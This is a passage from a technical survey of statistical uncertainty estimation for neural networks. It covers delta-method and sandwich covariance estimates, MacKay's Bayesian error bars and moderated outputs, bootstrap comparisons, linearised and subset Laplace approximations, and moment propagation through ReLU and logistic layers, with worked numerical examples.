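C ≈ (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ(σ²I)Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ = σ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹,

and the prediction variance is σ²gᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹g. In practice θ* is unknown, so the analyst evaluates the derivatives at θ̂. The usual estimate of σ² is the sum of squared residuals divided by N − P, where P is the number of weights. Averaged over the training inputs, the prediction variance is σ²P/N, so the error bars grow with the number of weights and shrink with the amount of data.

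Rivals and Personnaz (2000), in *Construction of confidence intervals for neural networks based on least squares estimation*, tested the formula on a network with two tanh units and seven weights. They trained it on 50 examples with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, so the average standard error should be about 0.1 × √(7/50) = 0.037. To find the true variance of the network's output, they generated 10,000 new sets of noisy targets and retrained the network on each. The formula's estimate from a single trained network came close to the true variance across the whole input range. For a network with two inputs, nine weights and 100 training examples, the formula was again satisfactory, except in a corner of the input space where examples were scarce and the output was steep.

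### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range for the mean output at a given input. If someone repeated the whole experiment many times, 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true mean. A prediction interval is a range for a single new observation, so it must also allow for that observation's own noise:

- confidence interval: f(x, θ̂) ± t s√(gᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹g)
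- prediction interval: f(x, θ̂) ± t s√(1 + gᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹g)

Here s is the estimate of σ, and t comes from Student's distribution with N − P degrees of freedom. For the seven-weight network t is 2.02, so at a typical input the confidence interval is ±0.075 and the prediction interval is ±0.215. With unlimited data the confidence interval would shrink to zero and the prediction interval to ±0.196. Using either interval in place of the other is a serious error. For example, a doctor who wants to know how far one patient's result may fall from the prediction needs the prediction interval.

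Both formulas assume the same noise level at every input. *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Dybowski and Roberts, 2001) describes how to avoid this assumption by training a second network to predict the squared residuals of the first. But residuals on the training data are too small, because the first network has partly fitted the noise in that data. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* (Heskes, 1996) instead uses residuals on held-out examples and adds the uncertainty of the mean, which matters most when the data set is small.

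### Three estimates of the weight covariance

The derivation above relied on squared error and constant noise. For a general loss, let ℓₙ(θ) be minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to example n. Two matrices describe how the loss varies near the fitted weights:

- H, the Hessian, is the sum over the examples of the second derivatives of ℓₙ.
- G is the sum over the examples of uₙuₙᵀ, where uₙ is the gradient of ℓₙ. Its usual name is the outer product of gradients, or the empirical Fisher information.

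At the fitted weights the total gradient is zero. Expanding it around θ* gives 0 ≈ u + H(θ̂ − θ*), where u is the total gradient at θ*, so θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹u. For independent examples, G estimates the covariance of u. First-order propagation then gives the sandwich estimator,

C ≈ H⁻¹GH⁻¹.

If the model's probabilities are correct, G and H agree in large samples, so the sandwich reduces to H⁻¹ or, equivalently, G⁻¹. For squared error with normal noise, both matrices then approach ZᵀZ/σ², which gives the earlier formula.

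The estimates differ when the noise model is wrong. For example, suppose the model is a single constant fitted to 100 readings, and it assumes a noise variance of 1 when the real variance is 4. Then H is 100 and G is about 400.

| Estimate of C | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Hessian, H⁻¹ | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Inverse outer product, G⁻¹ | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Sandwich, H⁻¹GH⁻¹ | 0.04 | 0.20 |
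| True value | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Noisier data make the gradients larger and G⁻¹ smaller, so the outer-product estimate shrinks when it should grow. Estimating the noise variance from the residuals would correct the inverse Hessian here, but a single variance is not enough when the noise varies from input to input. The sandwich estimate remains valid in that case. However, it describes only the spread of θ̂ around the best-fitting weights, so if no setting of the weights reproduces the true function, the interval ignores the resulting bias.

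The inverse Hessian also requires the weights to be at an actual minimum, because otherwise H can have negative eigenvalues and imply negative variances. G never has negative eigenvalues and needs no second derivatives, which is why it is popular for large networks.

Rivals and Personnaz compared the Jacobian formula σ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ with the inverse Hessian and the sandwich on a single tanh unit with 30 training examples. All three gave similar estimates, which were too high largely because they used the same overestimate of the noise variance (0.013 instead of 0.010). They preferred the Jacobian formula because it takes the least computation. However, their noise model was correct, so the experiment could not show the sandwich's advantage when the noise model is wrong.

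### MacKay's Bayesian error bars

David MacKay reached nearly the same formula in 1992 from Bayesian statistics, which treats the weights as random. Before training, each weight has a normal prior distribution with mean zero and variance 1/α. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data gives the posterior distribution of the weights. The posterior peaks at the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Practitioners already used this penalty and called it weight decay.

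The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred at the peak, with the same curvature there. If the noise has variance 1/β, its covariance is A⁻¹, where

A ≈ βZᵀZ + αI.

The variance of a new observation is then 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g, where the first term comes from the noise and the second from uncertainty in the weights.

The α in A limits how uncertain a weight can be. Suppose α = 1 and βZᵀZ has eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01. The posterior variances in those three directions are 1/101, 1/2 and 1/1.01, compared with a prior variance of 1. The data determine the first direction well and say almost nothing about the third. MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, defines the number of well-determined parameters as

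γ = P − α tr(A⁻¹),

which is 1.5 in this example. He used γ to choose α from the training data, by setting 1/α equal to the sum of the squared weights divided by γ.

MacKay won a 1993 contest to predict a building's energy use with networks of this kind, giving each input its own α so that training could suppress irrelevant ones. The organisers did not ask for error bars, so the win supports his way of choosing α more than the variance formula gᵀA⁻¹g. He trained about twenty networks for each task, with different starting weights and numbers of hidden units. The nine he selected for cooling water gave visibly different predictions, and their average did better on validation data than any one of them. A normal distribution around a single peak can't represent those differences.

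### Redundant weights

A common objection to error bars for weights is that a network's weights have no unique true values. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every weight attached to a tanh unit. A network with one hidden layer of four tanh units therefore has 2⁴ × 4! = 384 equivalent sets of weights.

Hwang and Ding answered this objection in 1997. They proved that for a layer of logistic units (an S-shaped function like tanh, but running from 0 to 1) with no redundant units, swaps and sign reversals are the only such transformations, as Weihs and Jastrow (2020) recount in *Class Prediction by Prediction Intervals for Neural Nets*. Reversing a logistic unit's sign also requires adjusting the output's constant term. These equivalent solutions are separate points that give identical predictions, and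 gᵀCg has the same value at each. The usual large-sample prediction interval is therefore valid even though the weights are not identifiable.

The condition about redundant units matters more in practice. If a hidden unit has an output weight of zero, its input weights have no effect, so their columns in Z are zero and ZᵀZ has no inverse. A saturated tanh unit causes the same problem because its constant output duplicates the network's output bias. In 1998 De Veaux and colleagues reported that standard intervals worked well with large training sets but became unreliable on small ones if training ran to convergence, when ZᵀZ could be nearly singular. Stopping training early tended to make the intervals too wide. They recommended weight decay.

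Rivals and Personnaz instead rejected oversized networks. They calculated the condition number of Z, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, and discarded any network whose condition number was much above 10⁸. In one test, the true function was a smooth wave that was highest at the left end of the input range and died away to the right. With 200 examples, they rejected networks with seven or more hidden units and chose one with four. With 30 examples, they rejected those with five or more and chose one with two.

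To choose among the remaining networks, they used the same tangent to estimate the error on each example if training had left it out:

rₖ/(1 − hₖ), with hₖ = zₖᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹zₖ,

where rₖ is the ordinary residual. The mean squared leave-one-out error was 1.1 times the training error with 200 examples and 2.1 times with 30, a warning that the smaller set was inadequate. With 30 examples the formula still estimated the variance well, but two hidden units could not reproduce the function, so the interval was in the wrong place over part of the range.

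Another way to handle a singular matrix is to use the pseudo-inverse, as Weihs and Jastrow did. It assigns zero variance to every direction that the data leave undetermined. Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and every training example has x₁ = x₂, so the data determine only w₁ + w₂. At the new input (1, −1), the prediction is w₁ − w₂. The pseudo-inverse gives this prediction zero variance, even though the data contain no information about it. A prior variance of 1 for each weight gives a more sensible variance of 2, although this value comes entirely from the prior.

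As in the earlier tanh example, gᵀCg may be small because the function is flat rather than because data are plentiful. In an industrial problem with 69 examples, Rivals and Personnaz found that the error bars were small in one region with very few examples because the fitted output barely varied there. In another sparse region, where the output was steeper, the standard error exceeded the noise, and they recommended collecting more data.

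### The bootstrap and the starting weights

The bootstrap estimates the standard error without using the tangent or the Hessian. The analyst draws N examples from the training set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and trains a new network on them. They then repeat this 25 to 200 times and use the spread of the networks' predictions as the estimate.

Tibshirani (1996), in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, compared the bootstrap, the delta method based on the Hessian, and the sandwich estimator. The bootstrap performed best, partly because it captured the variability due to the choice of starting weights. Training starts from random weights and may end in different minima, but the delta method's variance, gᵀCg, is computed around only one of them.

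Rivals and Personnaz disputed the result. They argued that training only once on each bootstrap sample badly overestimates the variance, because some runs end in poor minima. They thought Tibshirani missed this because his reference values also came from single runs. In their test with the seven-weight network, they trained twice on each of 300 bootstrap samples, starting once from the true weights and once from the weights fitted to the original data. The bootstrap variance was still far from the reference, and using 1,000 samples did not bring it closer.

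The disagreement is largely about which variance to estimate. Rivals and Personnaz trained several times and kept the lowest minimum, so they treated variation between starts as a nuisance to remove. For someone who trains once and uses whatever network results, that variation is part of the uncertainty, so Tibshirani's reference is the right one. Most users of large networks do this because searching for the lowest minimum is impractical.

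### Moderated outputs for classifiers

A two-class network computes a logit a and converts it to a probability with the logistic function ψ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Weight uncertainty gives the logit a variance v = gᵀCg. If the logit is 2 and v is 10, the probability is 0.881, and approximating ψ by its tangent as well gives a standard deviation of 0.33, so the error bar extends well above 1. The tangent approximation also leaves the estimate at 0.881, however uncertain the weights are.

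MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued for averaging the probability over the posterior distribution of the weights. His approximation uses the tangent only as far as the logit, which it treats as normal with mean m and variance v. The remaining task is to average ψ(a) over that distribution:

1. Replace ψ(a) with Φ(ka), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The slopes at zero are ¼ and k/√(2π), so they match if k² = π/8.
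2. Write the average of Φ(ka) as the probability that Z is less than ka, where Z is standard normal and independent of a. The difference Z − ka is normal with mean −km and variance 1 + k²v, so this probability is Φ(km/√(1 + k²v)).
3. Convert Φ back to ψ by the same approximation.

The result is the moderated output,

p ≈ ψ(m/√(1 + πv/8)).

For a logit with mean 2, it gives the following values.

| Variance of logit | Moderated output | Exact average |
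|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.817 | 0.816 |
| 10 | 0.711 | 0.710 |

Moderation moves every probability toward ½ but never across it, so with two classes and equally bad errors the predicted class stays the same. The change matters when one kind of error is worse than the other or when the system can decline to decide. A hospital that refers every case with a probability below 0.8 to a specialist would refer the case in the last row and accept the other two. MacKay reported that moderation improved performance, and Dybowski and Roberts say that it typically improves cross-entropy, a score that penalises confident mistakes.

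Dybowski and Roberts also argue that a confidence interval around a class probability is redundant for a Bayesian, since the averaged probability already includes the uncertainty of the weights. That holds for a single decision with fixed losses. Someone deciding whether to collect more data still needs v, because a probability of 0.71 could come from a well-determined logit of 0.9 or an uncertain logit of 2.

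### Keeping the flat directions of a large network

MacKay worked with a few hundred weights and computed A⁻¹ directly. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019) applied the method to two small image classifiers. The larger had 122,570 weights, so its covariance matrix would have 15 billion entries. They avoided storing it by computing only the K largest eigenvalues of H or G and the matching eigenvectors.

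Leaving out the other eigenvalues would be a mistake. A large eigenvalue of H marks a direction that the data determine well, so it contributes little to the variance, which depends on H⁻¹. Most of the uncertainty is in the flat directions. Nilsen and colleagues trained with weight decay at a rate λ, which adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian of the average loss. If all the eigenvalues beyond the first K are close to λ, then

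gᵀCg ≈ (1/N)[Σₖ (qₖᵀg)²/λₖ + (|g|² − Σₖ (qₖᵀg)²)/λ],

where qₖ is the eigenvector for λₖ, |g| is the length of g, and both sums run over the K computed pairs. The last term covers all the remaining directions without computing any of them. With λ = 0.01, a flat direction counts a thousand times as much as one with an eigenvalue of 10.

The outer-product version takes time proportional to KNP and memory proportional to KP. Nilsen and colleagues proved a bound on the approximation error and found that the error was close to zero when the smallest eigenvalue was near λ, even with K far below P.

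Training had not reached a minimum, so the exact Hessian had some negative eigenvalues. These varied greatly with the starting weights, which suggests that they carry little information about the data. After Nilsen and colleagues corrected the negative eigenvalues, the Hessian and outer-product versions gave perfectly correlated uncertainties. Incorrect classifications had higher uncertainty on average than correct ones. This makes the uncertainties useful for ranking images but doesn't show that their sizes are correct.

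### Why the tangent model predicts better than sampled weights

Instead of computing gᵀCg, one can draw random weights from their posterior distribution and run the network with each draw. When the posterior is a Laplace approximation, this usually works worse than linearizing the network.

Consider the network y = w₁w₂x. Suppose that many precise measurements show the slope w₁w₂ to be 1, that the fitted weights are both 1, and that each weight has a prior variance of 1. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same small amount leaves the product unchanged to first order, so the approximate posterior has its full prior variance of 1 in that direction. A draw from it has the form

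w₁ = 1 + δ/√2 and w₂ = 1 − δ/√2,

where δ is standard normal. The product is 1 − δ²/2, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The sampled networks therefore contradict the precise data that produced the posterior. The tangent at the fitted weights, 1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1), equals 1 for every draw.

The general reason is that A = βZᵀZ + αI is the exact posterior precision (inverse covariance) of a linear model whose features are the gradients zₙ. That linear model is the linearised network, so the weight distribution should be used with the tangent. In the original network, the weights that fit the data lie along a curved set, and a wide normal distribution extends far outside it. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) note in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* that Foong and colleagues proposed the linearised Laplace approximation in 2019 to address the ordinary version's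 severe underfitting. The linearised version's prediction for a new observation is normal with mean f(x, θ̂) and variance 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g, as in MacKay's formula.

### Using only some of the weights

To save computation, many practitioners apply the Laplace approximation to a subset S of the weights and treat the others as known. Raha and colleagues proved that this always underestimates the full linearised-Laplace variance, averaged over inputs, and that enlarging the subset never makes the error worse. The main idea takes one line. For any positive definite A,

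gᵀA⁻¹g = max over v of (gᵀv)²/(vᵀAv),

and restricting v to changes in the chosen weights can only lower the maximum.

A diagonal approximation keeps every weight but ignores the off-diagonal entries of A, so it can make the error bars too wide or too narrow. Suppose A is a 2×2 matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it.

| Output | Full A | First weight only | Diagonal of A |
|---|---|---|---|
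| w₁ + w₂ | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| w₁ − w₂ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Raha and colleagues select the weights with the largest average squared gradients. An older method keeps the weights with the smallest diagonal entries in A, which appear to be the most uncertain. Such weights are often uncertain because the output hardly depends on them, so they add little to the prediction variance. Raha and colleagues proved that, for large samples and when the gradients have a certain symmetric correlation structure, their method chooses the best subset of its size and the older method chooses the worst. A second method, Greedy-Laplace, starts with twice as many candidates and accounts for their correlations as it narrows them down.

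They tested both methods on a network with 98,801 weights that predicts a song's release year, and on an image classifier with 1.7 million weights. On both networks, the standard deviations were substantially closer to those of the full approximation than those from the older selection methods. The greedy version did clearly better on the larger network. Because the full approximation could itself be poor, they also checked how often 95 percent intervals contained the true value. On the song data, with large enough subsets, the coverage approached that of an ensemble of separately trained networks.

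### Delta Variances and the weather simulator

*General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, Google DeepMind, 2025) applies gᵀCg to any quantity computed from a trained network. Suppose a network estimates that a patient has a 0.95 chance of surviving one year, with a standard error of 0.01. If the yearly chance p stays the same, the ten-year chance is p¹⁰ = 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. The slope of p¹⁰ at p = 0.95 is 10 × 0.95⁹ = 6.3, so the standard error of the ten-year chance is 6.3 × 0.01 = 0.063. Only g changes from one quantity to another, so the same C works for all of them.

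The simplest version uses a diagonal C. The popular training algorithm Adam already keeps a running average νᵢ of the squared gradient for each weight, so the variance estimate is

(1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ²/(νᵢ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This takes one gradient calculation per prediction and no change to the training. Adam squares the gradient of a whole batch of examples, so the estimate generally needs rescaling before it can serve as an absolute variance.

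Schmitt and colleagues tested a diagonal C on GraphCast, a network that predicts the world's weather six hours ahead and then runs repeatedly on its own output. They trained a smaller version on a coarse grid, using weather from 1979 to 2013. For this network and a second one with a different design, they estimated the uncertainty of 126 quantities, including rainfall, maximum temperature and the cube of the wind speed, which determines wind power. The forecasts extended to five days, or 20 steps of the network.

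They then compared the estimates with the actual forecast errors from 2018 to 2021 in three ways: how fast the average error fell as they removed the most uncertain forecasts, how well the standard deviations correlated with the errors, and how much probability the estimates gave to the observed weather. Ensembles had the best average quality. Delta Variances gave similar results with the least computation of any method tested, and adjusting the weight of each layer on a small validation set improved those results.

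None of the three measures tests the absolute size of the variance. The first two depend only on relative sizes, and for the third, Schmitt and colleagues fitted a scale factor and a constant noise term to earlier data. Forecast errors also include the unpredictability of the weather itself. The results therefore support Delta Variances as a computationally light way to tell more reliable forecasts from less reliable ones, but they need recalibration before they can serve as error bars.

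### Non-convex training

The classical derivation assumes that the fitted weights approach one true θ* as the amount of data grows. A neural network's loss is non-convex, so it can have many separate minima, and training may end near any of them. Schmitt and colleagues justify the delta method assuming only a local minimum with an invertible Hessian and bounded second derivatives.

Suppose training reduces the weight of example i in the average loss from 1/N to (1 − ε)/N. To first order, the minimum moves by (ε/N)H̄⁻¹uᵢ, where H̄ is the Hessian of the average loss, so the prediction moves by (ε/N)gᵀH̄⁻¹uᵢ. Take the variance of these movements over all N examples and multiply it by N/ε², the scaling that makes the result comparable with a sampling variance. This gives

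(1/N) gᵀH̄⁻¹ḠH̄⁻¹g,

where Ḡ is the average of uᵢuᵢᵀ. It is the sandwich estimate again. It now measures how much the prediction depends on individual training examples, without any claim about a true θ* or a posterior distribution. The price of the weaker assumptions is a narrower meaning, since the result says nothing about other minima.

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, avoid non-convexity by a different route, the theory of the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the tangent at the starting weights remains accurate throughout. Training then amounts to linear regression on the starting gradients, which has a convex loss. The kernel K(x, x′) is the product gᵀg′ of the gradients at two inputs. Averaged over random starts, the trained network's prediction at x₀ is

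h₀(x₀) + k₀ᵀ(K + λnI)⁻¹(y − h₀),

where h₀ is the average output before training, k₀ holds the kernel between x₀ and the n training inputs, K holds the kernel between all pairs of training inputs, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The prediction is linear in the targets y. If these have independent noise of variance σ², its variance is σ² times the squared length of (K + λnI)⁻¹k₀, with no further approximation. Huang and colleagues go on to differentiate the prediction with respect to the whole data distribution, which also accounts for the chance selection of inputs.

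This argument justifies the formula for very wide networks, but the gradients of ordinary networks can change considerably during training. The computation also becomes heavy for large data sets, since 50,000 examples give a kernel matrix with 2.5 billion entries. Huang and colleagues recommend dividing such data sets into a few batches and retraining on each.

### Training randomness

Even with a perfect C, gᵀCg omits the randomness of the training procedure, which comes from the starting weights and the order of the examples. Huang and colleagues separate the two sources with an exact identity:

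total variance = variance, over data sets, of the average prediction + average, over data sets, of the variance between training runs.

Averaging m networks trained on the same data divides the variance from the training runs by m and leaves the variance from the data unchanged. If the data contribute a variance of 4 and the training runs contribute 6, a single network has a variance of 10 and the average of five has 5.2. An ensemble therefore makes predictions more stable, but the disagreement among its members measures only the variance from the training runs. Retraining on resampled data, as Tibshirani did, produces a spread that combines both sources of variance.

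Error bars can include both sources if the analyst computes gᵀCg for each member of an ensemble. Dybowski and Roberts add the average of these variances to the variance between the members' predictions, as in the earlier formula for uncertain land classes. If five equally weighted networks predict 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, each with a standard error of 1, the combined variance is 1 + 2 = 3. The standard error of any one network would be too small by a factor of √3.

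In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of current methods, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call ensembles of separately trained networks the gold standard and attribute their strength to the variety of minima the networks reach. They discuss the full-network linearised Laplace approximation only briefly and do not rate it separately, because most practical versions cover just the last layer. Raha and colleagues' result implies that a last-layer version gives smaller error bars than the full one, before any allowance for training randomness.

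## Mean and variance formulas for single layers, from 1990 to 2019

A tangent approximates an activation function using its slope at one point. If the pre-activation is Gaussian with a known mean and variance, we can instead compute the output's exact mean and variance by averaging over the whole distribution. Moment propagation repeats this step from layer to layer without drawing samples. But a nonlinear unit's output is not Gaussian, so the next layer needs a further approximation. Moment matching replaces the true distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance.

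The usual justification for treating a pre-activation as normal is the central limit theorem. A pre-activation is a sum of many terms, and such a sum tends to be close to normal even if the terms are not. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, call this justification loose. It fails if one term dominates the sum or if most of the terms rise and fall together.

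### Linear layers with fixed and random weights

Let h be the vector of activations entering a layer, with mean m and covariance S. The pre-activations are Wh + b, where W is the weight matrix and b is the bias vector. If the weights are fixed, the first-order rule gives the pre-activations a mean of Wm + b and a covariance of WSWᵀ. These formulas are exact because the pre-activations are linear in h.

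If the weights are uncertain, each term in the sum is a product wh of two random quantities. Suppose they are independent, with means μ_w and μ_h and variances V_w and V_h. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

Var(wh) = E(w²)E(h²) − μ_w²μ_h².

Each average square is the variance plus the squared mean. Substituting and multiplying out gives

Var(wh) = μ_w²V_h + μ_h²V_w + V_wV_h.

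If the terms are uncorrelated, the variance of the pre-activation is the sum of these variances over all the inputs, plus the variance of the bias.

First-order propagation gives only μ_w²V_h + μ_h²V_w and omits the product V_wV_h. This omission is why the weights on x₂ appeared to contribute nothing in the two-unit network. The product matters when both the weight and the activation are very uncertain. For a weight with mean 0.2 and variance 0.1 and an activation with mean 1 and variance 0.5, the three terms are μ_w²V_h = 0.02, μ_h²V_w = 0.10 and V_wV_h = 0.05, so the first-order variance is 0.12 instead of 0.17.

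### Integrating the ReLU exactly

Frey and Hinton (1999), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, gave the ReLU formulas, and Wright and colleagues know of no earlier use of them with neural networks. To derive them, write the pre-activation as X = μ + σZ, with Z standard normal, and let r = μ/σ. The unit is on when Z is greater than −r. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ(r) the probability that Z is below r. Three integrals over the range from −r to infinity are enough:

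- The integral of φ(z) is Φ(r), the probability that the unit is on.
- The integral of zφ(z) is φ(r), because the derivative of φ is −zφ.
- The integral of z²φ(z) is Φ(r) − rφ(r), by integration by parts.

The ReLU's output is μ + σZ over this range and zero elsewhere. Averaging the output and its square gives

E(ReLU(X)) = μΦ(r) + σφ(r),

E(ReLU(X)²) = (μ² + σ²)Φ(r) + μσφ(r).

The variance is the second result minus the square of the first.

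For an input mean of 0.5 and variance of 1, r = 0.5, Φ(r) = 0.691 and φ(r) = 0.352. The output mean is 0.5 × 0.691 + 0.352 = 0.698. The average squared output is 1.25 × 0.691 + 0.5 × 0.352 = 1.040, so the output variance is 1.040 − 0.698² = 0.553. The tangent gives an output mean of 0.5 and variance of 1 because it treats the unit as always on, although the unit is off for 31 percent of draws.

The error in the mean can matter more than the error in the variance. Suppose the next layer sums 100 independent units like this one, each with a weight of 0.1. The exact sum has mean 6.98 and standard deviation 0.74, while the tangent approximation gives 5 and 1. Its mean is too low by 2.7 of the exact standard deviations, because the shifts in the mean all have the same sign and add up, while the random variations largely cancel.

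At μ = 0, the mean is σ/√(2π) and the variance reduces to the value quoted earlier for a ReLU at its kink.

A threshold unit outputs 1 for a positive pre-activation and 0 otherwise. Its mean is Φ(r) and its variance is Φ(r)(1 − Φ(r)), or 0.691 and 0.213 in the example. The tangent approximation gives zero variance because a step function is flat on both sides of its jump.

### Replacing the logistic function with Φ

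The average of the logistic function ψ(a) over a normal distribution has no simple formula. The usual solution is to replace ψ(a) with Φ(ka), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and k² = π/8. MacKay's moderated outputs are based on this substitution.

A result in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) helps explain why this works. The logistic function ψ(a) is the probability that a threshold unit switches on when we subtract logistic noise from its input a. Using Φ replaces that noise with Gaussian noise, which has a similar bell shape and combines with the Gaussian uncertainty in a.

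The variance also requires the average of Φ(ka)². This is the probability that two independent standard normal variables are both below ka, which statistical software can compute. If a has mean 0 and variance v, there is a simple formula:

Var Φ(ka) = arcsin(ρ)/(2π), with ρ = k²v/(1 + k²v).

For a logistic unit whose pre-activation has mean 0 and variance 4, this method gives an output variance of 0.105. The exact value is 0.099, and the tangent-line approximation gives 0.25. The method also works for tanh, because tanh(a) = 2ψ(2a) − 1.

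Frey and Hinton avoided the substitution by using Φ itself as the activation function. They found no closed form for its variance, so they used an approximate upper bound,

p(1 − p)σ²/(σ² + π/2), with p = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)).

For a standard normal pre-activation, the output Φ(X) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is exactly 1/12, or about 0.083. The bound gives 0.097, and the tangent approximation gives 0.159. The bound is looser away from the centre, and at μ = 2 with a small σ it is nearly five times the true variance.

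Another approach, which Kuang and Lin trace to work on speech recognition, approximates the logistic function with pieces of exponential curves. This works because the average of an exponential over any part of a normal distribution has a formula in terms of Φ.

### Weight errors in hardware

Around 1990, engineers designing chips to run neural networks with fast, simple and inaccurate components needed to know how accurate the weights had to be. Many studied the Adaline, a threshold unit that outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum. A network of Adalines is called a Madaline.

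*Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Dzwonczyk, 1991) describes a common conjecture that these networks were inherently fault-tolerant. Supporters argued that a network distributes its information over many weights and that its thresholds stop small errors from spreading. Dzwonczyk noted that nobody had yet measured this tolerance.

Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990), in *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, derived an approximate probability that an output unit gives the wrong answer. This probability rises with the percentage error in the weights and with the number of layers, but hardly depends on the number of units per layer or weights per unit if these are about 100 or more.

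Suppose that each weight has an independent random error, typically about 10 percent as large as the weight itself. The intended sum and its error both grow as the square root of the number of weights, so their ratio stays at 0.1. If both are normal with mean zero, the error reverses the sign of the sum with probability arctan(0.1)/π, or 3.2 percent. Units in the next layer have inaccurate weights and also receive some wrong inputs, which raises the probability to 12 percent in that layer and 23 percent in the third.

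The calculation also undermines the argument about thresholds. In the first layer, the squared error of the sum is 1 percent of its average square. The threshold removes most small errors but turns the rest into errors of 2, the largest possible size. The average squared error of the output is therefore 0.032 × 4, or about 13 percent of its average square.

*Robustness of feedforward neural networks* (Piché, 1992) derived formulas for the output error variance of networks with threshold, sigmoidal (S-shaped) or linear units. The error grew in every layer, so Piché concluded that Madalines are not inherently robust. *The selection of weight accuracies for Madalines* (Piché, 1995) reported close agreement between such formulas and simulations, and used the formulas to choose the weight accuracy. For the same output error variance, threshold networks need more accurate weights than sigmoidal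 ones. The 1992 analysis averages over random weights and inputs, so it describes a typical network of a given design, not a particular trained one.

### Noisy weights and hidden causes

While hardware designers wanted to limit noise in the weights, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp added it deliberately. A weight that works even when it is very noisy needs few digits to describe, and they expected networks with simple descriptions to generalise better from small training sets. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, gave each weight its own mean and variance and trained both. The training objective balanced the cost of describing the weights against the expected squared error:

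E((d − y)²) = (d − μ_y)² + V_y,

where d is the target and y the output, with mean μ_y and variance V_y. The mean and variance of the output are therefore all that training needs.

They considered linearising the network but decided that this would defeat the purpose, since a tangent is accurate only for small amounts of noise. Instead, they proposed a table of each hidden unit's output mean and variance, computed in advance by sampling or numerical integration for many combinations of input mean and variance. The product rule for random weights then gives the moments of the output. With one hidden layer, the hidden units are independent because the input is fixed and each unit has its own independent weights. If the output units are also linear, the result is exact apart from errors in the table.

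Frey and Hinton worked on belief networks, which are models of how hidden causes produce data such as images. Each unit receives a weighted sum from the units above it, adds Gaussian noise and applies an activation function. Frey's *Continuous sigmoidal belief networks trained using slice sampling* had shown that the amount of noise can greatly change how such a unit behaves. With little noise, the unit is almost deterministic. With moderate noise, its output is roughly Gaussian, as long as the S-shaped curve is nearly straight over the range of the noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 150, less than 1 percent of the outputs lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the unit is practically a random switch, and the mean and variance describe its output poorly.

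Training the model requires inferring the hidden values behind each example, which is usually impractical to do exactly. Frey and Hinton approximated the distribution of the hidden pre-activations by independent Gaussians and adjusted their means and variances to fit each example. They derived the formulas above because the training objective depends on each unit's output only through its mean and variance.

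One test used 1,000 images of 6 by 6 pixels, each containing either horizontal or vertical bars of varying brightness. A network with 16 ReLU units learned to represent individual bars, but a network with only binary hidden units did not. On handwritten digits, with 4,000 training images, a network with two layers of ReLU units made fewer errors than nearest-neighbour classification or factor analysis, a standard linear model of hidden causes. Both differences were significant at the 5 percent level.

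### Noisy speech

Speech recognisers often clean up a recording before analysing it. The cleaning leaves some error, which may be much larger at some moments than at others. Earlier recognition methods that accounted for this variation relied on Gaussian mixture models of speech. Astudillo and Neto (2011), in *Propagation of uncertainty through multilayer perceptrons for robust automatic speech recognition*, extended the idea to neural networks with fixed weights and uncertain inputs.

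Astudillo, Abad and Neto (2012), in *Uncertainty-driven compensation of multi-stream MLP acoustic models for robust ASR*, reported consistent improvements over cleaning alone on AURORA4, a collection of noisy recordings. In 2015, Abdelaziz and colleagues applied the approach to deep networks and compared Monte Carlo, the unscented transform and the exponential approximation to the logistic function. Averaging the network's scores over the uncertainty further improved recognition. The shift in the mean is useful in itself here, because it changes which words the recogniser chooses.

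### Dropout and Bayesian training

Dropout is a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero at each step. Sida Wang and Christopher Manning introduced fast dropout in 2013 to avoid simulating these random choices. If training keeps each input hⱼ with probability p, the pre-activation has mean pΣwⱼhⱼ and variance p(1 − p)Σwⱼ²hⱼ². With 100 inputs of 1, weights of 0.1 and p = ½, the mean is 5 and the variance is 0.25. Wang and Manning treated the pre-activation as Gaussian with this mean and variance, and reported that training was about ten times faster.

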